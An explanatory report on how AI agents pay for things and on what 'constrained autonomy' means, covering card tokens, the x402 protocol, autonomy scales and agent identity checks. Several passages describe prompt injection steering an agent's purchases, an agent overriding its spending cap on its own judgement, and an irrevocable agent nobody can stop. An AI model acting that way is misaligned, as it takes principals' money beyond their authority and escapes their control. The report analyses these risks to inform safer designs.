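# What counts as constrained autonomy for AI agents that can spend money

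## How an AI agent comes to spend money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Many agents only read, search and write. Some can now also buy data and computing time, order goods, settle invoices and trade on exchanges, using money that belongs to a person or organisation known as the agent's principal. Until recently, shopping assistants could compare products and find links, but a human still had to enter the payment details and finish the order, according to Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card*.

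Companies that build AI agents that make payments tend to describe the agents' autonomy as constrained, meaning that the agents can act freely within limits set by somebody else. Depending on the company, the limit may be a verified identity, a spending cap, a credential that works only for certain payments, a signed instruction, or a person's approval of each purchase. Whether any of these is enough depends first on how the money moves and who can stop it along the way.

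### The parties to a payment

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents over blockchains, distinguishes the language model from the agent. The model generates text, including proposals for what to do next. The agent is the program around it, which keeps a memory, passes the model's proposals to tools such as a browser or a wallet, and feeds the results back to the model for the next round. So the model itself can only write text that amounts to "pay this shop $139", and other software either acts on it or doesn't.

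The model provider is the company that trains and runs the model, and it may not be the company that runs the agent. The agent pays through a wallet or a card issuer. A wallet is software that holds card credentials or, on a blockchain, the secret key that signs transfers. The issuer is the bank that gave the principal a card and that approves or declines each charge. The merchant is whoever gets paid, which may be a shop or a server that sells data. The payment rail is the system that moves the money to the merchant, such as a card network, a bank transfer scheme or a blockchain. Agents that pay over blockchains mostly use stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The stablecoin is usually USDC, which tracks the US dollar.

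One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI supplies a model, an agent and, since November 2026, a wallet. Two checks that look independent may therefore depend on the same firm.

### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a principal tells an agent to find wireless headphones under $150, an example from The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. The agent software adds this request to its developer's standing instructions and sends both to the model. The model proposes a search, and the software runs it and returns the results to the model. After several rounds of this, the agent has put a $139 pair of headphones in a basket.

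To pay by card, an agent typically uses a token issued by the card network. The token is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the merchant handles the real number. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes OpenAI's wallet as working this way. The agent enters the token at the checkout, and the merchant's payment processor sends the charge through the network to the card issuer, which approves or declines it. Approval comes quickly, but the merchant doesn't have the money until settlement, which commonly takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agents that earn and spend on blockchains.

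There are four places on this route where a check can stop the purchase.

The earliest place to limit an agent's spending is the text that the model receives. A developer or principal can write that the agent must stay under $150, or buy only from shops the family has used before. This costs nothing, and it can express wishes that card networks have no field for. But it works only as far as the model follows it, and the model also reads the text on the shop's web page. Someone who plants instructions in that page, an attack called prompt injection, may steer the agent to a different purchase. In a summary of research that it commissioned with the analytics firm Artemis, Visa lists a malicious prompt that redirects an agent's spending among the cases where nobody yet knows who should be responsible for the loss.

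The second place to set a spending limit is the software that runs the agent. Ordinary code between the model's proposal and the tool that carries it out can compare the price with the limit and reject the request if it is too high. Clever wording on a web page doesn't change the result of that comparison. But the agent can bypass the check if it can edit its own files or get the card details another way.

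The wallet or issuer comes next, and Philips (2026), an engineer at the US bank Lead Bank, thinks control belongs there. He worries about a workaround that he says most teams use, giving the agent a company card or a reusable key. Such credentials end up in scripts and in systems that nobody designed to hold them, and an agent that keeps retrying a failed purchase can run up real charges before anyone reconciles the accounts. He prefers a design in which the wallet keeps the signing keys out of the agent's process. The agent submits a payment, and the wallet approves it, denies it or requires further approval before any money moves. Card issuers and networks also run their own checks, and The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* notes that they still do so when an agent is the buyer. On a blockchain, the check can be built into the asset or the account itself. Zhang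 and colleagues describe token allowances, which cap what a named spender may transfer, and programmable wallets, which run the owner's rules before each operation.

The merchant is the last party that can stop a purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that some retailers ban AI agents outright. Others block them by accident, because they tuned their fraud defences to stop automated checkout and a wanted bot looks much like an unwanted one. Either way, the refusal mainly protects the merchant, who cannot know that the principal set a limit unless somebody sends it with the order.

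Controls later in this route are firmer but rely on less information about the purchase. An instruction to the model can specify comfortable headphones for a nine-year-old, but it can't force the model to comply. The issuer can block the charge, but it knows little beyond the amount, the merchant, the time and the card's history. Much of the disagreement about constrained autonomy is over whether weak enforcement or limited information is easier to accept.

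### What the agent holds

How heavily the principal must rely on checks depends on the agent's access to money. In the oldest arrangement, the agent has no access, so it prepares a purchase and a person pays. A mistake then takes some of the principal's attention, but it loses money only if the person paying also misses it.

A different arrangement gives the agent a restricted credential that draws on the principal's own account. Visa's plan with OpenAI is of this type. The Next Web describes card tokens bound to a specific agent, with the network authorising charges in real time, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reports that users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that a company's agent needs permission to spend rather than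 money of its own, so the treasury can keep its cash in one place. Because the credential is backed by the whole account or credit line, the possible loss is large if the restrictions are loose or fail.

The remaining arrangement is a funded wallet that the agent controls. The principal moves a sum into it and the agent spends from that sum. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, has given developers tools for this since 2024 (Riley, 2026, *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*). The balance sets a crude limit on spending, but within that limit nothing stops the agent unless the wallet also has rules. The agent's degree of control also varies. An agent that holds the secret key can sign any transfer, whereas one that has to send each transfer to a wallet service for signature may be refused.

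Some products fit more than one of these categories. Coinbase for Agents, which the exchange launched in June 2026, can operate from an isolated portfolio or from the user's main balance. The software is the same either way, but the sum at risk may differ by orders of magnitude, so it is hard to tell from a product's name how tightly it constrains the agent.

### Payments that can come back, and payments that can't

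If the headphones arrive broken, a cardholder can ask for a chargeback. According to Banxa, a cryptocurrency payments company, the cardholder complains, the bank takes the payment back from the merchant, and the questions come afterwards. The United States wrote this into law in the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, and most card markets created something similar. Chargebacks are feasible because a card payment is a chain of entries in the books of institutions that have all accepted the network's rules, and each institution can debit the next.

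A blockchain transfer adds an entry to a shared ledger that accepts only additions, and no bank in the middle can pull the money back. The US Federal Trade Commission tells consumers that cryptocurrency payments typically can't be reversed and typically lack the legal protections of cards. The State of Connecticut's *Cryptocurrency Risks* warns that the money usually comes back only if the recipient returns it. A stablecoin's steady price doesn't make its transfers any easier to reverse.

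Card payments are easier to reverse than blockchain payments, but card protections cover only eligible disputes, such as The Paypers' example of a defective item. It is harder to dispute a purchase of headphones that work perfectly but that the principal never wanted. Visa concedes that chargeback deadlines and rules of evidence assume human speed and one clear order to point to, and that there is no settled way to reverse a payment once agents are paying other agents thousands of times an hour. The difference still affects how constraints should be designed. If a check fails on a card payment, the dispute process may still correct the mistake, but a check on a blockchain payment has to work before the transfer, because afterwards the money can be recovered only if the recipient chooses to return it.

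### Paying per request: the x402 loop

Given all this, it may seem odd that anyone would put an agent on a blockchain at all. The reason is small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* cites a standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, so a merchant selling a five-cent data request would pay about six times its price in fees. And agents' purchases do seem to be small. OpenZeppelin (2026), a blockchain security company, relays a report by the firm Keyrock that put the median agent payment between one and ten cents, with 76% of payments below the thirty-cent fee. (Visa's summary goes further and calls the average payment a fraction of a cent, but its own totals for the most used protocol, $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions, work out at about 14 cents.)

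That protocol is x402. It takes its name from a status code in HTTP, the protocol by which browsers and servers exchange web pages. The code 402, "Payment Required", has been there since the 1990s, reserved but never standardised for common use, as IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft internet standard, puts it. Coinbase and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare developed x402 to give the code a job, and it launched in May 2025. In outline, following the current documentation from Coinbase, the loop runs like this:

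1. The agent requests a resource from a server, say one day's shipping data.
2. The server responds that payment is required and gives the price, the recipient and the forms of payment it accepts.
3. The agent's wallet signs a payment, and the agent repeats the request with that signed payment attached as proof.
4. The server has the payment verified, normally by a facilitator, a service that checks the signature and later submits the transfer to the blockchain.
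5. The server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment, and the server returns the data with a confirmation.

An agent paying through x402 doesn't need to open an account or go through a checkout page. Circle, which runs two facilitators, stresses that x402 is only a way to negotiate a payment that some other system makes, not a payment system itself. On a blockchain, the payment is what *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) calls an authorised transfer, in which the payer signs and someone else submits. Fireblocks, a company that safeguards digital assets, describes a version in which the signature covers one transfer of a specific amount and leaves no standing approval. Some sellers instead ask for a maximum and collect only what the buyer used.

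Keeping each signature narrow doesn't limit an agent's total spending. An agent that signs for five cents a thousand times has spent $50, and no step in the basic loop tracks the total. Something outside the loop has to do so, such as the agent software. The second version of x402 lets developers add their own logic there, before or after a payment. A slide from a conference talk, OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), places budget and expiry in an "agent policy" around the loop.

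The order of the steps also favours the seller. The buyer signs the payment before seeing the data, and facilitators broadcast payments without verifying that the server carried out the service. *A402* (2026) proposes a different protocol to close this gap. Paying five cents for junk data once matters little, but an agent can buy junk all night, and because the payments are final, its user has no obvious way to dispute them.

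Hodge (2026) goes further in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence company TRM Labs, concluding that no human approves an x402 payment and that controls such as a hold or a review queue "have nowhere to sit". This is true once the payment has been signed. Before then, a wallet of the sort that Philips describes could refuse to sign or wait for a person's approval, although the protocol doesn't require it to do either.

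Hodge estimates that agents account for only a small share of this traffic. He counted about $52.7 million in settlements through known facilitators since May 2025. He then removed payments that addresses made to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that looked like the work of agents, or less than $2 million in well over a year. The range is wide because a script and an agent leave identical records on the blockchain. His tests treat a payer that always pays the same price as a script, which he admits would miss an agent with a single job.

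### Four cases

The same parts combine quite differently from one use to another:

- An agent that buys data pays a few cents per call, perhaps thousands of times, usually from a funded wallet and with no way to recover the money.
- An agent that books a family trip makes a handful of large card payments, and whether it chose well depends on dates, names and preferences that the card issuer never sees.
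- An agent that pays supplier invoices sends a company's money to payees who write the bills themselves, a use that Visa is piloting with the invoicing firms Bill.com and Billtrust, according to CryptoPotato's *Visa Launches AI Agent Wallet That Lets US Users Earn OUSD*.
- An agent that trades on an exchange account can lose its principal's money without paying anyone it shouldn't, because a bad trade goes through just as smoothly as a good one.

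## Four meanings of constrained autonomy

No regulator, standards body or card network appears to have adopted a definition of constrained autonomy for agents that spend money. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that participants in the law firm's discussion had no single agreed definition even of "agent". *The Mills Review* (2026), a report on AI from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, criticises the current use of the label "agentic" for older rule-based software with little autonomy.

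### Who uses the phrase

People who write about agents and money use the terms "bounded", "conditional", "governed" and "constrained" autonomy, and they mean different things by them. Kathryn McCall, the chief legal and compliance officer of the payments company Trustly, argues for "bounded autonomy" in PYMNTS's *Growth of AI Agents Puts Corporate Controls to the Test*. She asks, for example, whether an agent can create an invoice but not release the money without human review. She also recommends privileges that expire and a switch that pauses the agent at critical points such as high-value payments.

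Visa uses "conditional autonomy" for a stage in which agents complete low-risk purchases from start to finish within narrow, preset limits. Unlike in the previous stage, no person confirms each payment. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes constraining autonomy by a transaction's value or risk. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a survey, uses "constrained role" for an agent whose authority is revocable by its user and narrow in scope, amount and time, with a limit of, for example, 100 USDC a day.

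Others use the phrase to describe the agent's record or conduct. *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, a TechRadar article by an executive at the invoicing software company Basware, describes "Governed Autonomy" as a ladder on which an agent starts by making recommendations, earns more authority one process at a time, and can also lose it. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) treats bounded autonomy as a measurable and trainable skill of acting when it is safe and otherwise handing the case to a person. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets the most demanding standard, saying that financial institutions need agents that can "act within mandates, produce evidence, withstand manipulation and remain accountable".

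### Capability, access, authority and autonomy

Some of this confusion comes from treating autonomy as the same thing as capability, access or authority. *Governing AI Economic Agency* (Donnat, 2026) separates these three as what an agent could do, what it can do and what it may do. A trading agent built on a general-purpose language model has the capability to devise a derivatives strategy, because it can use the model's knowledge of derivatives. It lacks access if it has no account on a derivatives platform. Even with an account, it lacks authority if its principal has forbidden derivatives.

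Donnat writes the relation between these as sets of actions:

$$A_{\text{actual}} \subseteq A_{\text{pract}} \cap A_{\text{auth}} \subseteq A_{\text{theor}}$$

Here $A_{\text{theor}}$ contains everything the agent's capabilities allow, $A_{\text{pract}}$ what is feasible where it runs, $A_{\text{auth}}$ what the rules permit, and $A_{\text{actual}}$ what the agent tends to do. The formula works better as a statement of the goal than as a description, because it places everything the agent does inside $A_{\text{auth}}$, while Donnat says in the same passage that agents can still act outside the norms. The payments to worry about are those the agent can make but isn't permitted to, which are in $A_{\text{pract}}$ but not in $A_{\text{auth}}$.

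*Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for security managers, distinguishes autonomy from authority. Authority is which actions the AI may take, and autonomy is how much of the work it does without a person. An agent that pays one electricity bill each month unsupervised has little authority but a lot of autonomy. A purchasing agent that may propose any order, but must wait for approval each time, has a lot of authority but little autonomy.

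A person can therefore approve one payment without enlarging what the agent may do alone. *Provable Authority* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking who may make commitments on an organisation's behalf, gives the example of an agent that handles a company's invoices. An employee, Jane, has delegated payments to approved vendors to the agent, within limits of $5,000 and $25,000. When an invoice exceeds what the agent may pay alone, the agent can send it to Jane, who has her own authority to approve it. Her approval covers only that transaction, and the protocol checks the agent's next proposal against the same limits as before.

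### Five roles, or eight dimensions

Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out the best-known scale of autonomy for AI agents in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They stress that this is the developer's choice, since the same capable agent can be built to any of the five levels, which are named after the role left to the user. GoCardless, a company that collects bank payments, adapts examples for each role from the FCA's report in *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026).

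| Role of the user | How the work divides | Example in payments |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The customer pays each bill by hand |
| Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over | The customer sets up a regular payment with help |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for guidance | The agent flags a cheaper provider |
| Approver | The agent acts, but asks when it is stuck or the step is consequential | The agent prepares a payment and the customer approves it |
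| Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | The agent manages recurring bills within set limits |

ChatGPT Wallet launched at the approver level. According to ENSafrica's *When AI Picks Up The Tab* (2026), users approve each purchase, but OpenAI has indicated that they may later be able to delegate purchases within limits on spending, product category or time.

That later version would be hard to place, because "observer" now has two meanings. For Feng, McDonald and Zhang, an observer can read the agent's logs but can't give it any input, and has no control except an emergency switch that shuts everything down. The FCA borrowed the five roles but describes its observer as monitoring a system that acts "within boundaries set in advance". A bill-paying agent with a tight cap fits the FCA's description. The cap doesn't affect the agent's level on the original scale, which measures how much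 the user takes part and not how much is at stake, so an agent with a $5 wallet and one with a $5 million wallet can be at the same level.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that an outside body test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level on their scale at which each agent may operate. A certificate would have to be renewed if the agent's tools or surroundings changed. These certificates would have the same gap, because they would show a merchant or bank whether a person takes part in the agent's decisions but not how much money the agent could lose.

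Donnat objects to using a single scale. She splits autonomy into eight dimensions: perception, modelling (interpreting what it perceives), planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. Her trading agent reads the news, interprets it and plans strategies by itself, but it trades within position limits, can't create further agents and doesn't update itself. A single scale would rate it as moderately to highly autonomous, without showing that its freedom is mostly in analysis and planning.

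She then loosens the arrangement in two steps. First, the firm's managers remove the position limits and let the agent trade derivatives. Later, regulators allow automated entities to enter binding commitments, and clearing houses start accepting positions directly from agents. The agent's capabilities stay the same, and its principal changes nothing in the second step, yet by the end the agent can bind the firm to obligations faster than people can supervise. Donnat admits that a bank couldn't yet verify her "high" and "low" ratings, but the example is a good reason not to treat constraint as a property of the agent alone.

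### Four conditions

None of the people quoted so far sorts the uses of the phrase in this way, but most of what they ask for comes down to one or more of four conditions:

1. The possible loss is bounded. Somebody fixes a sum before the agent starts, and the principal can't lose more than that sum, whatever the agent does.
2. Every act lies within granted authority. The agent makes no payment that the principal hasn't permitted.
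3. Every act serves the principal's purpose. A principal who knew the facts would agree that each payment helped with what they wanted.
4. A person can stop or undo every act. For each payment, somebody has the power and the time to block it or to get the money back.

A bounded loss is the easiest of the four to arrange, but it guarantees very little about how the agent behaves. If a principal puts $50 in a wallet, gives the agent the key and never adds more money, the loss can't exceed $50. The agent may still send all of it to a stranger without authority. The bound also holds only if the agent can do nothing except spend the balance. An agent that can borrow or sign contracts may leave its principal owing more than the wallet ever held.

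An agent can stay within its authority, however, and still cause a very large loss. Suppose a company lets its agent pay any invoice from an approved supplier, with no maximum. If a supplier types two extra zeros, the agent can pay the inflated amount without exceeding its authority. Mastercard warns that an agent could agree to pay $400 for a loaf of bread, because agents without constraints often optimise for agreement rather than the outcome. *Why agentic payments require an executable model of organizational authority*, by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, also points out that ten permitted purchases may together leave a company dependent on one supplier or scatter its data across several services.

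An agent can serve its principal's purpose and still exceed its authority. Suppose an agent's instructions limit it to spending $5,000, but it pays a $5,200 electricity bill one hour before the supplier would have cut off power to the owner's freezers. The owner may be delighted, but the agent broke its limit on its own judgement, and next time that judgement may be wrong. Principals presumably care most that the agent serves their purpose, which is also the condition that a product's settings are least able to guarantee.

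The power to stop an act depends on timing. If a treasurer has to approve every payment and has a day to consider each, the agent meets the fourth condition. It may still fail the first, because a treasurer who approves everything without checking may approve any amount. It may also fail the second, because the treasurer can approve a payment that the company never authorised the treasurer to make. A kill switch alone doesn't meet the fourth condition, at least when payments are final, because somebody usually uses it after the worrying payment has gone through, when it can stop only later ones.

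McCall's version of bounded autonomy combines authority with the power to stop, and Visa's conditional autonomy is mainly about authority and loss. Products also combine the conditions. MetaMask, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, offers a Guard Mode with limits on outflows, lists of permitted addresses and human approval, according to CryptoSlate's *MetaMask just gave AI agents a DeFi wallet with a leash*. Guard Mode partly meets three of the conditions, but it leaves the agent and whoever approves to judge whether a purchase is sensible.

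Gong's demand for evidence and accountability doesn't fit under any of the four. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes Visa's requirement that companies providing agentic payments register with the network and establish a defensible chain of authorisation, and part of that doesn't fit either. One could add a fifth condition for this, but a record by itself doesn't prevent a payment and is mainly useful afterwards, when people argue about who should bear the loss.

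### Limits that something enforces, and limits that the agent is asked to keep

The same limit can be an instruction to the model or a check in some other system. In terms of Donnat's sets, an instruction to spend less than $150 removes larger payments from $A_{\text{auth}}$ but leaves them in $A_{\text{pract}}$. A wallet that refuses to sign larger payments removes them from both sets. This is why Basware's executive can write that "instructions are not a control". In his example, an invoice agent needs to read a supplier's record but not to change the bank details in it, and the finance system should refuse the change whatever led the agent to attempt it.

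Sarkar offers a little evidence on the point, though from regulated work generally rather than payments. He ran an agent on 12 test cases with and without a supervisor, an ordinary program that blocks ungrounded answers and forces the agent to escalate. With the supervisor on, unsafe actions fell from four of the 12 cases to one, and the share of cases needing escalation that reached a person rose from 0% to 67%. He also tried to influence behaviour through training. In that test, which used eight cases, two nominally identical set-ups escalated 100% and 50% of the cases they should have. Sarkar himself says that with numbers this small the effect sizes mean almost nothing. The variation between the identical set-ups is still a reason to be wary of any limit that depends on how a model's training turned out.

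Token allowances and programmable wallets are two of several ways to enforce a limit on a blockchain. Zhang and colleagues describe contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, that accept or refuse an agent based on its role. Alchemy, which sells wallet tools, notes that some wallets give the agent its own key, which works only within limits the owner has set.

It also matters who can change the check. An agent usually runs on a host, a computer that a company operates. *ERC-8196*, a proposed standard for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, warns that a malicious host could steal keys, suppress the agent's output, or query the model repeatedly to influence what the agent does. If the host controls the software that enforces a spending cap, the cap constrains the agent but not the host.

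### What a program can check

An outside check needs a rule it can apply, and the amount, payee, currency and time of a payment are all easy to compare with a limit. Philips adds the rate of spending and the category of purchase. Zhang and colleagues rank designs by how much their rules can express, from plain permission to use a contract, through limits on single transactions, to rules that depend on past activity, such as a running total.

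No such rule can check that a hotel is good. A program can check that the room costs less than $200, that the booking allows cancellation and that past guests rated the hotel above 8 out of 10. These checks only approximate what the principal wants, and a hotel can pass all of them and still be next to a building site. The problem is much worse when an agent plans a whole family trip. Companies have the same difficulty with their own spending rules. Thoughtworks notes that experienced employees know why a rule exists and when to make an exception, and that much of this knowledge has never been written down.

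Some checkable rules depend on judgements expressed as numbers. *Policy Cards* (2025) proposes machine-readable rule files, and its example for a bank's payments agent uses fields such as a customer's identity status, a risk score and a screening score for the payee. Comparing a risk score with a threshold is trivial, but another system has to estimate the score, and if the estimate is wrong, the check will consistently enforce the mistake.

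Gong proposes placing the hard limits as close to the wallet as possible, where they hold even if the rest of the system misbehaves. For questions such as whether an allowed payee is also appropriate, Gong proposes thresholds for unusual behaviour, signed logs and escalation to a person. This division seems right, but the two parts give very different assurance. A program can guarantee a cap and a list of payees, but the best available check on whether a purchase serves its purpose is the opinion of a person or another model, and attackers know this. Gong says governance has to cover agents that are "authorised but manipulated", and such an agent can pass every check at the wallet while buying the wrong thing. *Tips for Leaders* advises requiring a person's approval or tighter guardrails for costly or irreversible actions when an AI reads untrusted content.

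### An agent that nobody can stop

An agent could run in hardware its operator can't open, hold the only copy of its key and pay its own running costs. There is a legitimate reason to lock out the operator. Ming Wu, the chief technology officer of 0G Labs, argues in BeInCrypto's *Crypto’s AI Agent Boom Comes With a Twist* that agents need places to run that no operator can access, because a compromised machine could expose wallet keys or trading strategies. Locking out the operator doesn't have to lock out the principal, since a wallet can give its owner a separate power to freeze it. In this example, though, the wallet gives no such power, and nobody can revoke the agent's authority.

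If the agent can't borrow, the principal can lose no more than the deposit. The agent may also serve its purpose well for years. It fails the condition that a person can stop or undo each act. Whether it stays within its authority depends on when the principal's permission is judged. If the principal permitted a class of payments at the start, and the hardware allows no others, every payment has the principal's original permission. But if authority means what the principal permits at the moment of payment, any payment made after the principal wants the agent to stop is outside its authority, even if it breaks no rule in the agent's code.

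The existing definitions disagree about this case. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* would exclude the agent because a constrained role has to be revocable. The agent also falls outside the scale that Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose, where even an observer keeps the emergency switch. The FCA's wording, which refers to boundaries set in advance and a human who monitors, seems to include it, although GoCardless, commenting on the same report, wants customers to be able to switch an agent off at any moment. Excluding the agent seems better because, as Donnat's trading example shows, changes elsewhere can make a sensible set of limits dangerous. A principal who can't revise the limits would have to foresee all of those changes when setting them.

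Outsiders may still be able to contain such an agent. Donnat suggests that banks, exchanges and other gatekeepers could make access depend on an agent's properties and withdraw it without the principal's involvement. Withdrawing access might prevent further damage, but it wouldn't recover the principal's deposit.

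## Identity: which agent is paying, and for whom

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent may want to know which software sent it, who operates that software, whose money it is spending, and whether that person authorised the purchase. Companies tend to call all of this "agent identity", although answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. If a thief takes over somebody's account with a well-known shopping assistant, the shop can identify the software, its operator and the card, but the purchase is still unauthorised. An unknown home-made script, on the other hand, may be buying exactly what its owner asked for.

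The industry calls the checks Know Your Agent. They establish which agent is acting, who answers for it and what it may do. The name is modelled on "know your customer", the checks that banks make on people who open accounts. Know Your Agent is meant to cover more than those checks, which don't establish what a customer has permission to buy.

### How a shop checks a signed request

Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by their network address or by a line of text they send to describe themselves. Anyone can copy the text, and many unrelated companies rent addresses from the same cloud provider. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a replacement called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent signs its requests. The agent's operator creates a private key to make the signatures and a linked public key that anyone can use to check them.

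Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both build on this. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, describe how the check works when Cloudflare carries it out for a shop:

1. The developer registers the agent with Visa, which lists the agent's public key in a directory.
2. The agent requests a page from the shop and attaches a signature. The signature covers the shop's domain, the page, a start and end time, the key's identifier, a tag that indicates browsing or paying, and a nonce, which is a string that the agent uses only once.
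3. Cloudflare looks for the public key in its own cache, and fetches it from the directory if it isn't there.
4. Cloudflare checks that the current time falls between the start and end times, that the nonce hasn't appeared recently, and that the tag is one the protocol allows.
5. Cloudflare rebuilds the signed text from the request and tests the signature with the public key. If anyone has altered the signed parts, the test fails.
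6. The shop's own rules determine whether the agent gets in.

In the sample request that Lohe and Allen print, the signature lasts for one hour. (The sample also carries Web Bot Auth's general tag instead of either of the tags that Cloudflare looks for, so as printed it would fail step 4.)

Web Bot Auth can also work without a card network. The agent publishes its public key at a web address and sends that address with each request so the shop can fetch the key. The address serves as the agent's identity. As Meunier and Major explain, a valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address, but not who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. They put authorisation and delegation outside the protocol's scope. The signature covers the contents of an order only if the agent includes a digest of them in what it signs. Encryption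 normally protects the order on its way to the shop, but without that digest the signature can't be used later as evidence of what the agent ordered.

Visa adds a register of agents it has approved. Its *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) also provides for customer and card identifiers, and says the shop can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". But the signature in the steps above is made with the agent's key, not the cardholder's, so on its own it is only the operator's assurance that the permission exists.

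None of this is a finished, common standard. The IETF, which develops internet standards, has replaced Meunier and Major's individual proposal with a working-group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026). Visa said at the launch that its first specifications apply only to its own network. McConvey reports in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* (2026) that FIDO, EMVCo and the card networks are still working on shared identity frameworks.

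### What ERC-8004 registers

An agent that pays over a blockchain may have no card network to vouch for it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for public registers of such agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Ethereum's later version has three registers. The identity register gives each agent a numbered token, which points to a file with the agent's name, its description and the addresses where others can reach it. The reputation register holds clients' scores for the agent, from 0 to 100. The validation register holds the results of independent checks, such as someone else repeating the agent's work.

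Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, say that ERC-8004 provides spending limits, revocation mechanisms and a way for blockchain programs to tell agents' transactions from people's. The standard's text contains none of these. Both versions of the standard exclude payments from their scope, neither has a field for a spending cap, and the later version's only revocation function lets a client withdraw a rating. Registration under ERC-8004 therefore puts no limit on what an agent can spend, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a registered agent.

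The ratings are weak evidence too. According to the later version itself, someone with many addresses can still inflate a fake agent's reputation. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, counts about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 blockchains and about 194,000 ratings, less than one per agent on average. Its author runs one agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each, and no record on any of them shows that the three identities belong to the same agent.

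The table compares what a recipient can learn from each kind of credential, including the one that has caused the most trouble for banks.

| What the agent presents | Which software? | Who operates it? | Whose money? | Did they authorise it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's bank password | Unknown | Unknown | The account holder's | Unknown |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | Whatever uses a key published at a web address | At most, whoever controls that address | Unknown | Unknown |
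| A Trusted Agent Protocol signature | An agent on Visa's register | The developer that registered with Visa | Visa allows identifiers for the customer and card | The operator vouches for it |
| An ERC-8004 entry | Whatever the token's owner describes | A blockchain address, perhaps with no name attached | Unknown | Unknown |

### Banks and shops that turn agents away

In October 2026, Axios and Reuters reported that large US banks were blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. According to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, some customers had given an AI assistant their username and password, and the assistant had logged in as them. Some agents reportedly tried to do things the customer hadn't asked for. The reports didn't confirm any customer losses, and Morgan Stanley, which blocks such agents, said it had seen no rogue agents on its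 platforms. A banking source cautioned Reuters that a login isn't necessarily unauthorised if the account holder shared the password willingly.

Agents' attempts to access accounts appear to be few so far. Charles Schwab, a US broker, blocks attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, its chief executive said in IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. Schwab is developing a connection that would let agents read balances but not move money, and Citi already permits read-only access through approved providers. These arrangements do little to establish whether an agent is following the customer's wishes, but they make the question less urgent because no agent, whoever built it, can make an unauthorised payment through a read-only connection.

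Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that the larger lenders are blocking agents' transactions on their accounts until the industry has a way to verify agents. It also mentions a commercial motive, which is that banks rely on cheap deposits and an agent could move a customer's idle cash to a higher-interest account elsewhere. Better identification alone might therefore not persuade banks to allow these transactions.

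In a similar dispute, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent in its Comet browser that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from the site, finding "strong evidence" that it broke a US computer-hacking law. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the ban on 4 August. It considered Amazon unlikely to win on that law because Perplexity's users, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

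Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September. That decision covered only the temporary ban, and the lower court still had to decide the lawsuit.

The ruling treats the agent as something its user operates, which helps establish whom it acts for. It doesn't give Amazon a way to recognise the agent, and it lifts a ban on Perplexity without ordering Amazon to serve Comet. Walmart has chosen to work with agents. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company plans to let customers set spending limits or require approval for an agent's purchases.

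### Whether a name constrains anything

Verifying an agent's identity doesn't by itself limit losses, keep the agent within its authority or make it serve the principal's purpose. Suppose Visa has approved a shopping agent, the shop has verified its signature, and the agent holds a card token with no cap. The agent can still pay $13,900 for $139 headphones if the card's credit line allows it. The signature is also valid if a malicious web page has hijacked the agent, because the real agent is sending the order.

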